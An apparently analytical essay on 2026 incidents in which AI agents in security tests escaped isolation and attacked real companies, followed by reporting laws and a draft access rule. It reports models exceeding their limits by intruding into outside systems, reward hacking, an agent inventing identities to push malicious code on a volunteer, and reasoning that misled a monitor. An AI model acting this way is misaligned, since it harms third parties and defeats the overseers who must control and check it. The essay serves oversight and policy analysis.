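Anthropic also ran an experiment that resembles the NIH's attempt to create dangerous bacteria. It suspected that models become reckless partly because they train on tasks they can pass by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks and then gave it simulated hacking exercises. The model broke out of its simulated isolation and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

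The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause dangerous behavior, but it does not prove that they caused the real incidents. The result is still useful in practice, because developers can find and remove such tasks. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10 percent of its training environments. The problem extends beyond one company. According to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, AISI found that every frontier model it tested for cheating did cheat.

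### How the 2026 incidents came to light

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, found three incidents within a day, and told the affected organizations the following Monday. Other cases followed.

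| Case | When it happened | How people found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Staff found records in August that the first search had missed | September 9 |
| Anthropic, first three | April at the earliest | Staff searched past tests after OpenAI's disclosure | July 30 |
| Google | May | The testing company told Google in late July | September 18 |
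| Meta | By late July | The testing company says it told all relevant developers in late July | August 5 |
| AISI | July 25 to 28 | Security monitors flagged unusual outgoing data | August 4 |

AISI was the only one of these organizations to catch an incident in progress. Nobody was watching the test itself, and general security monitoring raised the alert three days after the behavior began. AISI then stopped all the tests within an hour. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first report had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

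The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases had a common cause. All took place in exercises run or built by Irregular, an outside testing company, and a mistake left the models connected to the internet when they should have been offline. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same security issues were behind the Google incidents and those at other developers. If someone had caught the January incident and warned everyone who used Irregular's exercises, the developers could probably have prevented the later ones. Nobody had connected the separate cases, just as nobody had connected the reactor valve failures before Three Mile Island.

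Developers also differed in how soon they told the public. Meta disclosed its incident within about a week of Irregular's notice. Google waited about seven weeks and confirmed its three incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports Google's account that its model stopped each time it realized the target was real, that no damage resulted, and that the affected companies were told. The delay probably caused little direct harm, since Irregular had already alerted developers and was fixing the fault, but it meant that outsiders did not fully know how widespread the problem was during those seven weeks.

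Meta blamed the testing company's misconfiguration (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester asked for a time-stamped account of the incident and asked whether Meta had informed any federal agency (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

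### A diagnosis that changed in six weeks

In July Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat reassured that the most recent model involved had stopped on its own after recognizing a real target.

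Researchers then reran the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself continued in most of its reruns, so it may originally have stopped by chance.

By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. An open connection still explains how the models reached outside systems, but fixing it would not have corrected their behavior. Blaming only the connection would be a mistake similar to the NRC's when it blamed only a valve for the Davis-Besse incident.

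AISI's case differed because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Some instructions had led agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. AISI also admitted that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that judgment.

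Anthropic and AISI made several changes:

- They tightened control of internet access. AISI staff must now justify it, and Anthropic wants testers to verify isolation before every evaluation.
- They check that each task has a permitted solution, since models are more likely to exceed their limits when it has none.
- Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if a connection is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
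- Anthropic has added monitors that block a suspicious action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. AISI is introducing similar monitoring.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents. The monitors that block actions caught the behavior reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the targets as simulated. A developer therefore can't treat a model and its monitor as independent safeguards if the monitor relies on the model's account of what it is doing.

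Anthropic has also given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. Outside investigators have less reason to prefer a diagnosis that suits the company, although METR, unlike the NTSB, can investigate only if the company agrees.

### What the law requires developers to report

These disclosures were largely voluntary. The main reporting laws set deadlines, but they mostly cover serious harm that has already happened.

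| Law | Models or developers covered | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

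The European Code of Practice adds specific deadlines for companies that sign it. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two are loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to a model's weights, when either leads to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

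Anthropic's four incidents do not seem to qualify under that wording. They caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and the company found no attempt to conceal what the models had done. The deception in AISI's test targeted a volunteer outside the company. California's accident-reporting law would therefore leave out some of the most informative near misses.

A better law would also cover any unauthorized entry into an outside system, even if it did no damage. Aviation's experience suggests protecting people who report promptly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which may encourage candor but also makes it harder for other developers to learn from them. A regulator could solve this by removing the company's name and circulating the cause within days. For the January incident, a short warning about open connections in one company's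 exercises would have been enough.

Incidents can also cross borders. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could help officials establish that an intrusion came from a runaway test rather than a deliberate attack, but only if the developer had noticed the intrusion and told its own government first.

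### Why companies change their rules

SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety policies at least once a year. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews. Developers who make a material change must publish the new policy and their reasons within 30 days. The law does not require the reasons to include evidence of lower risk, and the public may learn of a looser rule only after the developer has used it.

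Critics complain that companies loosen their safety policies for commercial reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping while competitors continued. OpenAI's policy is open to the same criticism because it lets the company adjust its requirements in response to rivals.

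Competition may justify reconsidering what a pause would achieve, but it is not evidence that a model has become safer. When the NIH relaxed its rules for E. coli K-12, it had test results and years of laboratory experience to support the change. Companies have also tightened their practices voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its pauses. The weakness of this voluntary approach is that the company judging the evidence and making the decision is also under commercial pressure.

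### A draft rule

The following rule is an inference from the framework of intelligent trial and error, and its numbers are invented. It would apply to a model that might be able to break into well-protected systems.

1. The developer starts with 100 vetted organizations, keeps the weights private, and monitors every job so that it can be stopped.
2. The developer may give access to ten times as many organizations once independent testers have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that failures are rare enough. A failure means a serious unauthorized action that the safeguards do not stop.
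3. Access returns to the previous step within 24 hours if a failure occurs in use, or if another developer reports one with a cause that this model may share.
4. An independent panel reviews every limit after six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.
5. Between reviews, the panel can tighten a limit immediately, but the order lapses after 60 days unless it publishes supporting evidence. It can loosen a limit only on the basis of published evidence about risk.

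The last provision borrows from the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty.

To set the test standard, suppose that each organization gives the model 100 jobs a day, that 1 job in 10,000 resembles the worst situations in the tests, and that the panel will accept one failure every 100 days. The rule of three then determines how many runs without a failure the testers need.

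| Organizations | Risky jobs a day | Highest acceptable failure rate in risky jobs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The standard gets stricter as access grows because more use creates more opportunities for failure. Testers should examine the model together with its safeguards, since users will get both. A model that attempts something harmful in 30 percent of risky jobs could qualify for use by 1,000 organizations only if its safeguards stopped at least 99.7 percent of the attempts.

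Suppose a developer releases such a model to 100 organizations after 300 clean test runs. By day 40, testers have completed 3,000 clean runs, and the developer expands access to 1,000 organizations. On day 75, an agent enters an outside company's system and the monitor fails to detect it. The next day, the developer limits access to the original 100 organizations.

This failure might be bad luck, since a model exactly at the permitted rate would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one failure in those 35 days. But it might also reveal a fault that the tests missed, so the restriction stays while investigators look for the cause. They find that the model's reasoning misled the monitor. The developer rebuilds the monitor, and testers add the new situation to their exercises. The old runs no longer count because the safeguards have changed. One of the new runs fails, so the testers now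 need about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000, with no second failure. They finish on day 150, and access expands again.

At the review on day 180, the panel finds from usage records that only 1 job in 100,000 was risky, a tenth of the rate originally assumed. The model can therefore serve 10,000 organizations at the same expected rate of failure, so the panel loosens the limit without asking for more runs. If risky jobs had been ten times as common as assumed, the same calculation would have cut access back to 100 organizations.

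The rule would delay some good models. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the second step allows, would still have a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. Clean runs would also be weaker evidence if the model recognized the tests, so the panel could not rely on them without monitoring actual use.

The rule would not suit a model that could help someone make a contagious weapon, because nobody could accept a failure every 100 days. For that danger, the developer would have to keep the strictest limits until studies of the separate steps in an attack gave good reason to relax them, rather than wait for an attack before tightening them.

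No existing body fits the panel's role exactly. The European Commission has legal powers, but they may not cover research before release. AISI has the technical expertise but not the legal power. AISI's incident in July is also a reason to keep the panel separate from the people who run the tests, since the panel may have to decide that a test is too dangerous to continue.
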